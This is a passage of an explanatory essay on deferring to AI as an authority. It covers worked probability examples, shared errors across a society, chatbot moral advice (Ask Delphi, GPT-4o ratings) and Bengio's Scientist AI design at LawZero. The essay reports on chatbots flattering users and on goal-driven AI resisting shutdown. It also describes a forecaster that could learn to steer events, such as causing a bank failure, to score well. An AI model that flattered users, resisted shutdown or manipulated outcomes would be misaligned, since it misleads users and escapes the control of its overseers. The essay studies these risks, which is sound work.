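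Lack and colleagues cite research that found a model's chain of thought sometimes differs from the process that produced its answer, and a shortened summary may differ further. They also cite evidence that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random. They conclude that companies should stop having models give users reasons for their answers.

This is an argument, not an experiment, and the experiments above support it only in part. The film AI had instructions to answer briefly, and people followed it anyway, so a display of reasoning isn't necessary for strong deference. GPT-4o gave a short explanation with every puzzle answer, right or wrong, so Shaw and Nave's results can't show how much the explanations contributed. To measure that, an experiment would have to show the reasoning to some people and hide it from others.

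The recommendation to drop reasons also seems too broad. If an AI says the ball costs 10 cents and the bat therefore costs $1.10, you can add the prices and get $1.20. The explanation helps you catch the mistake whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. Likewise, nobody needed to know how Claude had found the Riemann proof for it to be useful. Reasons do the most harm when readers can't check them, because then they only make readers more confident.

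### Preemption and the track-record argument

In the experiments, people followed wrong advice and ignored right advice, so neither trusting AI more nor trusting it less would fix both problems. More precisely, philosophers ask what should happen to your reasons for believing something when a source you have correctly identified as an authority on the subject tells you it is false.

According to preemption, the authority's verdict replaces your own reasons. You may remember them, but you stop counting them. Lange traces the main argument for this view to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. The argument is that if a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by always adopting its verdict, because whenever you let your own reasons override it, you replace a more reliable judgment with a less reliable one.

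Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions on some subject correctly and you answer 70% correctly. Suppose also that your errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to get a question wrong when you do. You will disagree on 32% of the questions. If you always side with the AI, you will be right 95% of the time, but if you toss a coin whenever you disagree, your accuracy will drop to 82.5%.

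The argument is appealing for AI because some systems have long, well-measured records, don't get tired, and give a layperson with no useful opinion a basis for deciding. But it works only if there is a record of right and wrong answers to the kind of question you are asking, and such a record is hard to compile for moral questions.

### Three objections and an alternative

Lange thinks that three familiar objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is an AI.

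The first is that an authority may not have considered everything you know. A human doctor might not have heard about your allergy, for example, but you would probably wonder about this and mention it. Lange fears that an AI's impressive record will make people assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study often left out important symptoms, which shows how an AI can lack information that the user doesn't realise matters.

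His second objection is that bad authorities can become entrenched. A person who grows up in a community with bad authorities, and who always lets their verdicts replace other reasons, has no way left to tell that they are bad. An AI could make this worse by shaping what people read and by giving fewer signs of error than a hesitant or inconsistent human would. Some models now express doubt about a fair share of the questions they get wrong, so the claim about signs of error is less true than it was. But Marcoccia's participants saw no useful warning, and their confidence more than doubled.

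The third objection is that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. If a radiologist drops her own reading of a scan and adopts an AI's verdict that comes without reasons, she may end up with a true belief but not understand why it is true. She may also lose her skill at reading scans. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study which found that doctors who performed bowel examinations with AI assistance became worse at performing them unaided.

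Lange prefers the total evidence view, on which the AI's verdict is a weighty reason that you add to the reasons you already have. In practice he would have people defer to a recognised AI authority by default and withhold or reconsider their deference on any of four grounds:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
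- **Conflicting authority:** a human expert or another AI of similar reliability disagrees.
- **New evidence:** you have a reason of your own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The two views are more similar than they sound. Preemption applies only to a source that is an authority on the subject, so someone who accepts preemption can also stop deferring when the question falls outside the AI's domain or when the AI turns out to be unreliable. Both views need some further way to choose between authorities that conflict. They disagree mainly about the fourth ground, whether your own reasons should ever count against a source you still regard as an authority.

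Each ground also requires the user to know something about the system. The film questions were clearly outside the model's domain, but to recognize this, participants would have had to know that a model trained mostly on text is weak on visual details. Nobody has validated a general-purpose chatbot on every subject that people ask it about, so users often can't tell whether a question is outside its domain. Lange's rules work better for a hospital that buys a scan-reading system with a published error rate than for a person who asks a chatbot a question on a phone.

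### When you and an AI disagree

The example with a 95% AI and a 70% user shows what your own opinion is worth. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the results should on average be:

| | You are right | You are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI is right | 665 | 285 |
| The AI is wrong | 35 | 15 |

You disagree on 285 + 35 = 320 questions, and the AI is right on 285 of them, or 89%. So on both the total evidence view and preemption, you should still side with the AI, but the two views differ on how confident you should be. Under preemption, you set aside your own opinion and are 95% confident in every answer the AI gives. If you count your own opinion as well, as the total evidence view requires, you are 89% confident after a disagreement and about 98% confident after an agreement, since you are both wrong on only 15 of the 680 questions on which you agree.

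Although your opinion is much less reliable than the AI's, and disagreement alone is never enough reason to choose your answer over the AI's, you can use your disagreements to decide which answers to check. The AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 questions, and 35 of them are among the 320 answers you disagree with. Checking those answers, about a third of the total, would catch 70% of the AI's errors. Checking the same number at random would catch only about a third.

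Now suppose the AI is right only 60% of the time on this subject. You will disagree on 460 questions in 1,000, and you will be right on 280 of those, or 61%. Keeping your own answer when you disagree is now the better policy, even though your accuracy hasn't changed and the AI may sound the same. A 95% record in one subject is therefore a reason to defer to the AI in that subject, but using it to settle a question in another repeats Croesus's mistake.

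Often you won't know which case you are in. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the question is of a kind the AI gets right 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is of a kind the AI gets right 60% of the time. If you and the AI then disagree, there is a 76% chance that the AI is right. The disagreement also raises the chance that the question is of the second kind from 20% to 26%.

Your own reliability also varies. You may be right 70% of the time in general but 99% of the time about certain things, such as which medicines give you a rash. If the AI contradicts you about one of those, there is an 84% chance that you are right, even though the AI is more reliable overall. This is the strongest case for the total evidence view, because a strict preemptionist would give up an answer that is probably right.

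A preemptionist could reply that people are bad at telling when they are 99% reliable, and that those who allow themselves exceptions will make too many. The finance experiment is consistent with this, since its self-described experts increasingly passed over good advice. But the argument depends on people misjudging their own reliability, so the right policy may differ between people. Those whose confidence has proved well calibrated can reasonably make more exceptions than others.

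All of these figures hold only if your errors are independent of the AI's. If you and the AI picked up the same mistake from a website, your agreement is much weaker evidence than the 98% figure implies. The same is true if you ask the AI first and form your opinion afterwards. It would be better to write down your own answer before you see the AI's, but that is hard when the advice appears automatically, as it did in Study 4.

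### When everyone relies on the same source

A policy that makes each person more accurate can make a whole society more fragile. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. About 300 of them will be wrong on a typical question, but the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect of majority voting in 1785.

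If all 1,001 people instead copy an AI that is right 95% of the time, each of them becomes more accurate, and the average number of wrong people per question drops from 300 to 50. But they are all wrong on the same 5% of questions, so as a group they are no more reliable than the AI. A majority vote of 15 people answering independently would do as well.

This result can occur even if only a third of the group copies the AI. When the AI is wrong, those 334 people are wrong, and so are about 200 of the 667 who think for themselves. That makes about 534 wrong answers, which is a majority, so the vote is wrong nearly every time the AI is.

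Which arrangement is better depends on whether mistakes do more harm when they happen together. If 1,001 people are each choosing a washing machine, an average of 50 bad choices is better than 300, and it hardly matters whether they happen together. A country can usually absorb the failure of a few banks in a year. But if every bank uses the same model to judge loans and the model misjudges one kind of loan, the banks may all fail in the same month, leaving none strong enough to rescue the others. Hospitals that all adopt the same wrong treatment, or governments that all dismiss the same threat, would be in a similar position.

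The risk also grows with the number of decisions. If each of 20 independent decisions has a 5% chance of a shared error, there is a 64% chance that everybody is wrong on at least one. With a better AI that was right 99.9% of the time, everybody would be wrong together on one question in a thousand. That rate may be fine for film trivia, but it is high for irreversible decisions that could each kill millions of people.

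Shared errors are also harder to notice. In the worked example, the user disagreed with the AI on 70% of its mistakes. When everyone copies the AI, nobody disagrees with it, and Lange's ground of conflicting authority can never apply because no independent authority remains. His entrenchment objection then applies to a whole society. If somebody does find the error, a single AI has an advantage because its developer can correct it for everyone at once, whereas 300 people with 300 different misunderstandings have to be corrected one by one.

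People read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks, so their judgments are never fully independent, and their majorities are wrong far more often than Condorcet's calculation implies. Shared error can be reduced but not eliminated. Using several AI models helps only if they make different mistakes, and Humanity's First Exam showed that models from different companies can share a blind spot. For decisions that could cause a disaster, it may therefore be worth paying some people to form a view before they see any AI's recommendation, even if each of them is wrong more often than the AI.

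## Moral and spiritual questions put to chatbots

People ask chatbots what they ought to do, even though they may never find out if the advice was bad. A hospital can learn that a treatment is wrong when its patients don't recover, but no later event may show that moral advice was wrong.

### Ask Delphi

In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington launched a website called Ask Delphi. Visitors typed an action or a question and got a short moral verdict, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". Visitors sent 3 million queries in a few weeks, according to Fortune. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) later put the total at more than 4 million.

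The site ran on a language model that had already been trained to answer common-sense questions. Many moral judgments depend on common-sense knowledge. For example, you can't see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin unless you know about electric shocks. The researchers then trained the model on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that these judgments came mainly from educated white Americans who do small paid tasks online.

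Delphi predicted how the Americans whose judgments it was trained on would judge a new situation described by a visitor, without being given any rule against killing or lying. This made it fairly sensitive to context. Its answer for killing a bear was "it's wrong", but it answered "it's okay" if the aim was to save a child and "it's wrong" if the aim was to please a child. On situations held back from its training, Delphi matched the Americans' judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4.

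The 92.8% measures agreement with one group of people. Delphi may well have been an authority, in Jäger's sense, on what educated Americans think about everyday conduct, but the test could not show whether those Americans were right.

Delphi's designers said they had not meant it as a moral authority, but they worried that users might treat it as one. Yejin Choi, a senior member of the team, compared it to a person with good manners. People interact in ethically informed ways, she said in GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, but "that doesn't mean one person suddenly becomes an authority over others". *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the project, argues that a model which issues moral judgments "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms", whatever its makers intend. The critics seem right at least about the wording, since the site gave verdicts such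 as "It's rude" when it could have reported that "most of the people we asked would call this rude".

Delphi's answers could also be inconsistent. When the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save others, Delphi's answer was yes for 100 others and no for 101. People don't usually make this mistake, though The Japan Times (2021) treats it as a sign that morality is as difficult for machines as for people. Delphi predicted each answer separately, so nothing required the two to agree. It could also fail on bizarre questions that almost everyone finds easy, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

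Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the roughly 8,000 combinations, most often for poor and homeless people and those from countries in conflict. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. Delphi probably rejected some statements because it treated the first wording as a description of the world, in which poor people often don't enjoy the right to own property. Delphi also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

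Two later versions were meant to correct such faults. For Delphi+, the researchers paid people to judge queries that the public site had got wrong and trained the model on the results, which cut the share of rights it rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%. The other version breaks a situation into parts, collects a judgment on each, adds general rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that conflicts least with them all. A reader can see which judgments the program discarded. Its makers had to choose the rules, so this version depends more openly on their moral views.

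### Do hidden workings create authority?

Webb Keane and Ambuj Tewari argue that divination gets part of its authority from the lack of an explanation for its answers. An answer that comes by chance seems disinterested, as if it came from beyond human beings. They use Ask Delphi to extend this claim to AI. Nobody can fully trace how a chatbot reaches its answers, not even the people who built it, and Keane and Tewari conclude that this opacity is part of the reason people see such systems as authorities.

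Keane and Tewari argue that opacity is part of the reason people trust chatbots. But people can trust an opaque machine for other reasons. Users of a pocket calculator, for example, would trust it just as much if it had a transparent case and a diagram. This doesn't refute the argument, since opacity could still be part of the explanation for chatbots, but it means that people's trust in opaque chatbots is little evidence for it.

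Opaque sources that nobody believes are a bigger problem for the idea that opacity adds authority. If a stranger on a train names the winner of tomorrow's horse race and won't say how he knows, few people will bet on that horse. Opacity probably adds authority only to a source that people already have some reason to respect, such as a god, a scripture or a technology they have seen in the headlines.

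In the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* (2023), Keane said that a search engine at least shows a range of sources, which implies there may be more than one answer, while a chatbot gives one answer and hides where it came from. But search companies keep their ranking formulas secret, so search engines are opaque too. Keane's contrast therefore suggests that hidden sources and a single answer matter more than hidden workings. Many chatbots now link to web pages, which makes their sources easier to check but does not make the model itself any easier to understand.

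To test the argument properly, researchers would have to give everyone the same advice and vary only how much people could see of how it was produced. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) instead varied whether a conversation partner was labelled as an AI or a human. They had 520 people discuss a personal decision about work or relationships with the partner, which was always an AI. About 65% of those who thought they were talking to an AI asked it at least once for a verdict, a decision or ready-made words, compared with 51% of those who thought they were talking to a human.

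This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opacity, because other people's minds are hidden from us too. The AI also had different instructions when it was presented as a human, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Within the AI group, people who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to ask for a verdict. This is some evidence against the idea that mystery is the main attraction, though it is only a correlation.

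Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer to the right test in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), which used apartment prices in New York. Some participants could see how a simple model calculated a price, and others saw only the result. The researchers found no significant difference in how closely the two groups followed the model. If hidden workings created authority in general, the people who saw only the price should have followed the model more closely. Keane and Tewari's argument may still hold for moral questions, but it remains a hypothesis.

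### Approval from a flattering source

A chatbot's answer may depend on what the user hopes to hear, unlike a verse picked at random. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes a study in *Science* which found that chatbots of mid-2025 endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. Tappin cautions that the harm depends on what people would have done otherwise. Some might have asked a friend who also flattered them.

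When a source approves too readily, its objections deserve more attention than its approval. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot approves of 90% of acceptable actions and 60% of wrong ones, and your action has a 50% chance of being acceptable. If the chatbot approves, that chance rises to 60%. If it objects, the chance that your action is wrong rises from 50% to 80%.

### How many people ask such questions

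In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Keane and Tewari's article in Fortune combines these answers, reporting that 10% use chatbots for emotional support or companionship, and its headline describes one American in ten as "reviving the pagan practice of prophecy". But someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day isn't consulting an oracle, and Pew's list of uses, which includes searching for information (42%), medical advice (20%) and news (13%), has no item for moral or religious questions.

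The article also cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which 49% of messages sought information or advice. That figure includes questions on every subject, and the study classified only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection.

Cheng and colleagues searched a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for personal questions. From 1.8 million conversations in English, they extracted about 60,000 prompts that might have a personal or subjective element. An AI classifier put 18% of these, roughly 11,000, into one of their categories of personal question. When people asked for a moral judgment or for help understanding someone, they sought a verdict in more than 90% of their prompts, as in "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" This doesn't show that they would accept the verdict, since most people would word the question the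 same way to a friend and then dispute the answer.

Fifty-two volunteers also let the researchers analyse their chat histories, about 141,000 messages. Among each person's personal questions, the odds that a question sought a verdict grew by about 40% a year, but such requests stayed flat as a share of everything the volunteers typed. The researchers had picked people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters, so the figures can't be extended to the public. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of request, and the volunteers tended to underestimate how often they asked for verdicts. Surveys might therefore miss a good deal of this use.

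Evidence about religious use is mostly anecdotal. *An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, 2026) discusses the journalist Sam Kestenbaum's report on Americans who say they reach spirits through ChatGPT. They think the spirits were always there and that the chatbot is a faster Ouija board, not a living thing. This is closer to the Greek idea of an oracle than anything in Pew's list, because these people trust the spirit they think is speaking, much as visitors to Delphi trusted Apollo. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) describes research on 43 cases of delusion linked to AI. In some of them, users thought they were in touch with the universe or a higher power. Neither source can show how common such beliefs are.

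In a survey that Pew published in September 2025, 73% of American adults said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

### GPT-4o against a newspaper ethicist

Several experiments have asked people to rate moral advice from AI. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on dilemmas from The Ethicist, his New York Times column. People recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy found the two sets of advice about equally useful.

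In 2025, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-4o, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

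These ratings show what people find convincing. They are evidence that the advice is right only if raters tend to rate right advice above wrong advice, and the experiment couldn't test that because nobody had the right answers. A similar panel in ancient Athens, where slavery was legal and widely accepted, would probably have preferred an adviser who said to return a runaway slave.

*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people judged an AI's moral verdict partly by whether it matched their own belief. An AI adviser could therefore earn high ratings by telling people what they already think, and companies that train models on users' approval encourage this.

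High ratings are some evidence of good advice, since a reader may prefer one piece of advice for a good reason, such as that it considers an elderly mother's interests when the other leaves them out. Ratings from people who have thought hard about such cases are more informative, which makes the panel of academics and clergy the most useful part of the earlier study. But Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people preferred AI advice that experts considered worse. Dillion and colleagues measured only "perceived" expertise, and were careful to use that word in their title. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might well get higher ratings, but there would be the same doubt about what they mean.

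### Whether anyone can be an authority on ethics

It is hard to justify deferring to a source on ethics by its track record, because people don't agree on the right answers to the questions they most want to ask. Professional training hasn't produced agreement either. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, philosophers divided roughly into thirds over whether morality is mainly about consequences, duties or good character.

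Keane and Shapiro propose that chatbots that sound like gods should show some of their evidence and make clear that they are "only giving probabilities." This would work well for a medical question. A forecaster's 70% means something because people can count how often such forecasts come true, but nobody can do the same for a chatbot's moral judgment that an action is "70% likely to be wrong."

A bad record can still disqualify a moral adviser. A source that gets the clearest cases wrong deserves no trust, and contradictory answers about 100 and 101 lives count against a source whichever answer is right. Many moral disputes also depend on ordinary facts, such as whether a punishment deters crime, and an AI can have a good record on those. But passing all these tests wouldn't show that a source is right about a hard case, just as Delphi's correct answer about the stew didn't show that it understood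 wars.

Your own later judgment can provide a kind of track record. Suppose you quarrel with ten people over several years, and each time a friend privately notes who was in the wrong. If you eventually come to agree with the friend in nine cases, you have some reason to think the friend sees such things sooner than you do. The notes have to stay private, because otherwise the friend may have influenced your judgment. Few people who consult a chatbot about their quarrels could meet that condition.

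Peter Singer defended the idea of moral expertise in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that someone who knows the main moral concepts and arguments, has time to collect the facts and thinks carefully about them is more likely to reach a sound conclusion than someone who does none of this. An AI could plausibly fit much of this description. On this view, you recognise an expert by the quality of their reasons. An expert might point out a person you forgot to consider, or show that your principle would also permit something you find appalling.

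Similarly, mathematicians could accept Claude's proof without trusting Claude. But a proof checker starts from premises that nearly all mathematicians accept. Two valid moral arguments can reach opposite conclusions because one starts from the rights of the individual and the other from the welfare of everyone, and no program can determine which premise to accept. People may also mistake fluent reasons for good ones, which might partly explain the ratings of GPT-4o.

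You have to be able to judge an adviser's reasons to recognise it as an expert, but if you can judge them, you don't need to defer to it. The best answer is probably to check its reasons closely on several questions you understand well, and then give its opinion some weight on similar questions you don't have time to think through. That would justify modest trust in a narrow area, far less than people would give an oracle.

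### Moral deference to a reliable source

Other philosophers think there is something wrong with moral deference even when the source is reliable. Alison Hills (2009) gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. She asks a trustworthy friend instead of thinking about them herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

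If the friend is right, Eleanor now has a true belief, and perhaps even knows that eating meat is wrong, but she can't explain why. So she can't work out whether the same reason applies to fish, eggs or leather shoes, and has to ask her friend each time. Hills says Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Hills also thinks that a good person acts for the reasons that make an action right, and Eleanor's only reason is that her friend said so. Hardly anyone would object in the same way to a traveller who relies on a friend for the time of a train.

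The philosopher David Enoch (2014) replies that insisting on your own judgment can put your moral development ahead of the people you might harm. If a friend is more likely than you to be right about whether an action would wrong someone, ignoring the friend's view puts the person affected at greater risk. That person would presumably prefer that you did the right thing, even if only because your friend told you it was right. This argument seems convincing when the stakes for others are high and there is little time to think. It applies poorly to questions like whether to leave a partner or change career, where much depends on what the person asking cares about.

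Enoch's argument also works only if there is reason to believe that the source is more reliable, so it depends on solving the problem of the missing record. For a chatbot, it seems to support only caution: if a generally sensible model gives an objection to something that could seriously hurt another person, the user should stop and find out why. Hills could accept that, since people acquire understanding by finding out why.

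Cheng and colleagues describe ways to consult a source without deferring to it. People who toss a coin to make a decision sometimes feel disappointed by the result and realize what they wanted all along. The coin helps them even though it has no authority. An oracle's vague answers may have helped people in the same way, by making them interpret what they heard. A confident, specific answer from a chatbot leaves less room for interpretation. Users can regain some of that room by asking what considerations bear on a decision rather than which option to choose.

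### The Vatican's position

In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. It holds that humans, unlike machines, are moral agents, who choose freely, listen to conscience and bear responsibility for the result. It says people may use AI to help them decide, but they remain responsible for the decision.

The note also warns against looking to AI for the meaning or fulfilment that, in Christian belief, only God can give. It calls replacing God with something people have made idolatry, and suggests that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. It says that people would really be worshipping humanity, since humans made the machine.

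The Catholic Church accepts some moral deference, since it claims authority to teach on morals. It grounds that claim in revelation, not in a record of correct answers, and objects to deferring to a machine because a machine has no such authority. A non-believer can accept the point about responsibility without the theology, but will ask what evidence supports the Church's claim to authority, as they would for a chatbot's.

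A chatbot could still be an authority on what the Church teaches. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, is published, so anyone can look up whether it permits lying to protect someone. A Catholic who trusts a well-tested chatbot to report the Catechism correctly defers to the Church about morals and to the chatbot only about what the text says.

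## Scientist AI: a question-answering system built on purpose

Some AI safety researchers want to deliberately build an oracle, in the narrow sense of a system that only answers questions. They think it might be safer than an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. The idea goes back at least to 2012, when Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined it in *Thinking Inside the Box*. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, now leads an attempt to build such a system, which he calls Scientist AI.

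In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by giving people probabilities.

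Bengio and his co-authors think companies unintentionally give their models goals. Developers first train a model to imitate the writing of people, who have goals such as staying alive. They then reward the model for answers that people approve of, which can teach it to flatter or deceive.

### A world model and an inference machine

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes cause-and-effect theories to explain the data and gives each theory a probability. Given a question and a possible answer, the inference machine uses these theories to return the probability that the answer is true.

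A theory's probability depends on how well it predicts the data and how simple it is. The design measures simplicity by the number of bits (binary digits) needed to write the theory down, and each extra bit halves the theory's starting probability. A theory ten bits longer than another therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable, and has to predict the data that much better to become equally probable.

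The world model and the inference machine are separate because a theory can be short even when its consequences are very hard to work out. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Programs became better than any human at Go by practising on games they generated from the rules. Bengio and colleagues want the inference machine to learn similarly, from examples the world model generates, so that it needs less real-world data.

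The system also has to learn from human writing without believing all of it. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the training data will record only that the website made this claim. The system should separately assign a very low probability to the claim itself, because it conflicts with so much other evidence. An ordinary language model learns to predict what people would write next, which may be false.

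Two features are meant to keep goals from developing. The system remembers nothing from earlier questions, so it can't pursue a plan from one answer to the next. Its training also never rewards an answer for what happens after people receive it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) extend this rule to the choice between finished versions of the system. Developers may not pick the version whose forecasts turned out best after release, because that version might have done well by influencing events.

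### Averaging over rival theories

Suppose another AI proposes a software update for a city's water pumps. Under theory A, the pumps work independently, so the update has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure. Under theory B, they share a hidden component, which raises the chance to 50%. The theories fit the pumps' history equally well, but B takes two more bits to write down. A is therefore four times as probable as B, and if these are the only theories, A has a probability of 80% and B 20%.

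A system that trusted only the likelier theory would put the risk at 1%. Scientist AI would average over both:

*0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%*

If the city blocks any update with a risk above 5%, it would block this one based on the average, but would allow it based on the likelier theory alone. The estimate can also fall with new evidence. If three similar updates go smoothly, which would be unlikely if B were true, B's probability drops to about 3% and the estimated risk to about 2.5%.

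Averaging makes an estimate less extreme, but not always more cautious. If B had been the likelier theory, at 80%, averaging would have lowered the estimate from 50% to about 40%. Bengio and his co-authors therefore also suggest blocking an action if any plausible reading of a safety rule forbids it.

The average also covers only the theories the system has generated. If the real danger is one that neither A nor B includes, the system may confidently report a low risk. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would start the system with all the theories human scientists have proposed, but they accept that it could still miss a better one.

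### Honest but not infallible

Bengio and his co-authors call an answer "honest" if it depends only on the data and the starting assumptions, and not on what the answer might bring about. An honest system can still be wrong if its data are poor or it has too little computing power. They argue that Scientist AI would become accurate as data and computing power grow without limit, but they don't promise that it would converge on the truth about morality. So even a perfect version would need a track record before people had reason to rely on it.

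The 2026 paper is mainly about whether training could accidentally produce a dangerous predictor. Its main theorem can be written as:

*chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

R is calculated by grouping the predictors that training could start from, so that those in each group have about the same overall error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

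Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, Scientist AI checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make all 10,000.

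But mistakes are rarely independent. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 of them, and 1% of predictors had that flaw, the share would be 1%. Shared causes are a realistic worry because the best models in Humanity's First Exam tended to fail the same few questions repeatedly. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but nobody can yet calculate C or R for a real system. The theorem turns the safety question into two narrower ones, whose answers still rest on informal arguments.

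### What LawZero has built and tested

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The first will be a guardrail, a program that estimates the chance that another AI's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

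By late 2026 LawZero had published designs and arguments, but no test of a working Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. One important component, the program that would separate facts from claims in the training data, exists only as a list of requirements. In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA donated computing power, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

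LawZero has run experiments on models built by others. In one, researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models as the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers sometimes use one of these types of disturbance in training, the researchers discuss whether a model might notice that it is being trained. The experiment is relevant to the danger LawZero wants to avoid, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would avoid it.

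In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026), an outside researcher, tested whether seven ordinary models already have one property that Scientist AI's training aims for, which is that their probability estimates are consistent with one another. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that a news source is careful, and that a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if not. It should then give the report a 74% chance of being true (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%). Potash asked the models for each of these numbers in separate conversations and compared their direct answer about the report with the calculated one.

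GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within two percentage points on average, without LawZero's kind of training. Other models did worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, gave answers that conflicted in much the same way however Potash worded the question, so asking again would not have fixed the conflicts.

In all seven models, larger conflicts went with larger errors. Users can therefore use conflicts to spot doubtful answers without knowing the right ones. Repeating a question does this poorly. But a model can be consistent and still wrong if it misjudges the source and then calculates correctly from that judgment. Consistency also doesn't show that a model has no goals, since a model that lies skillfully can be consistent.

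### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even an oracle with no goals affects the world, because people act on its answers. A performative prediction changes the chance of the thing it predicts. Bengio and his co-authors mention an election forecast that influences the election.

Suppose a widely trusted oracle announces the risk that a bank will fail this month. If the announced risk is below 50%, customers stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it is above 50%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%.

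| Announced risk | Actual risk after the announcement | Do they match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 30% | 5% | No |
| 70% | 95% | No |
| 95% | 95% | Yes |

The oracle can announce 5% or 95% and be right either way. The customers would obviously prefer 5%, but both announcements score −19.9 on average on the logarithmic scale that Metaculus uses, so accuracy is no reason to choose one over the other.

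If an alarming forecast instead led to failure 98% of the time, announcing 98% would score −9.8 on average, better than the −19.9 for announcing 5%, because a nearly certain collapse is easier to predict than a small risk. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore learn to ruin the bank without any wish to harm it. LawZero's rule against rewarding answers for what happens afterwards removes this incentive, but the original tie between 5% and 95% remains.

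### Asking as if nobody will hear

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking instead how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer. This hypothetical question has just one correct answer, and the system can't influence the outcome in the world the question describes.

Publishing the answer can make it wrong and make the bank more likely to fail. Suppose the bank is weak and has a 60% chance of failing if nothing is announced. The oracle correctly answers 60%, but when somebody publishes that answer, customers panic and the risk rises to 95%. The 60% figure was correct only for the hypothetical case with no announcement.

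The 2025 proposal therefore has a second copy of the system judge whether releasing an answer would do harm, and withholds the answer if so. But if customers know that the oracle withholds answers only about banks in trouble, they will take a withheld answer as a warning. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and acknowledges that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis.

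### Separating the forecast from the choice

The 2026 paper treats an announcement as an action whose effects the system can predict. The predictor doesn't choose what to announce. It answers a series of questions such as "If we announce 30%, how likely is the bank to fail?" A separate program then looks for a number q that satisfies:

*q = the predicted chance of failure if we announce q*

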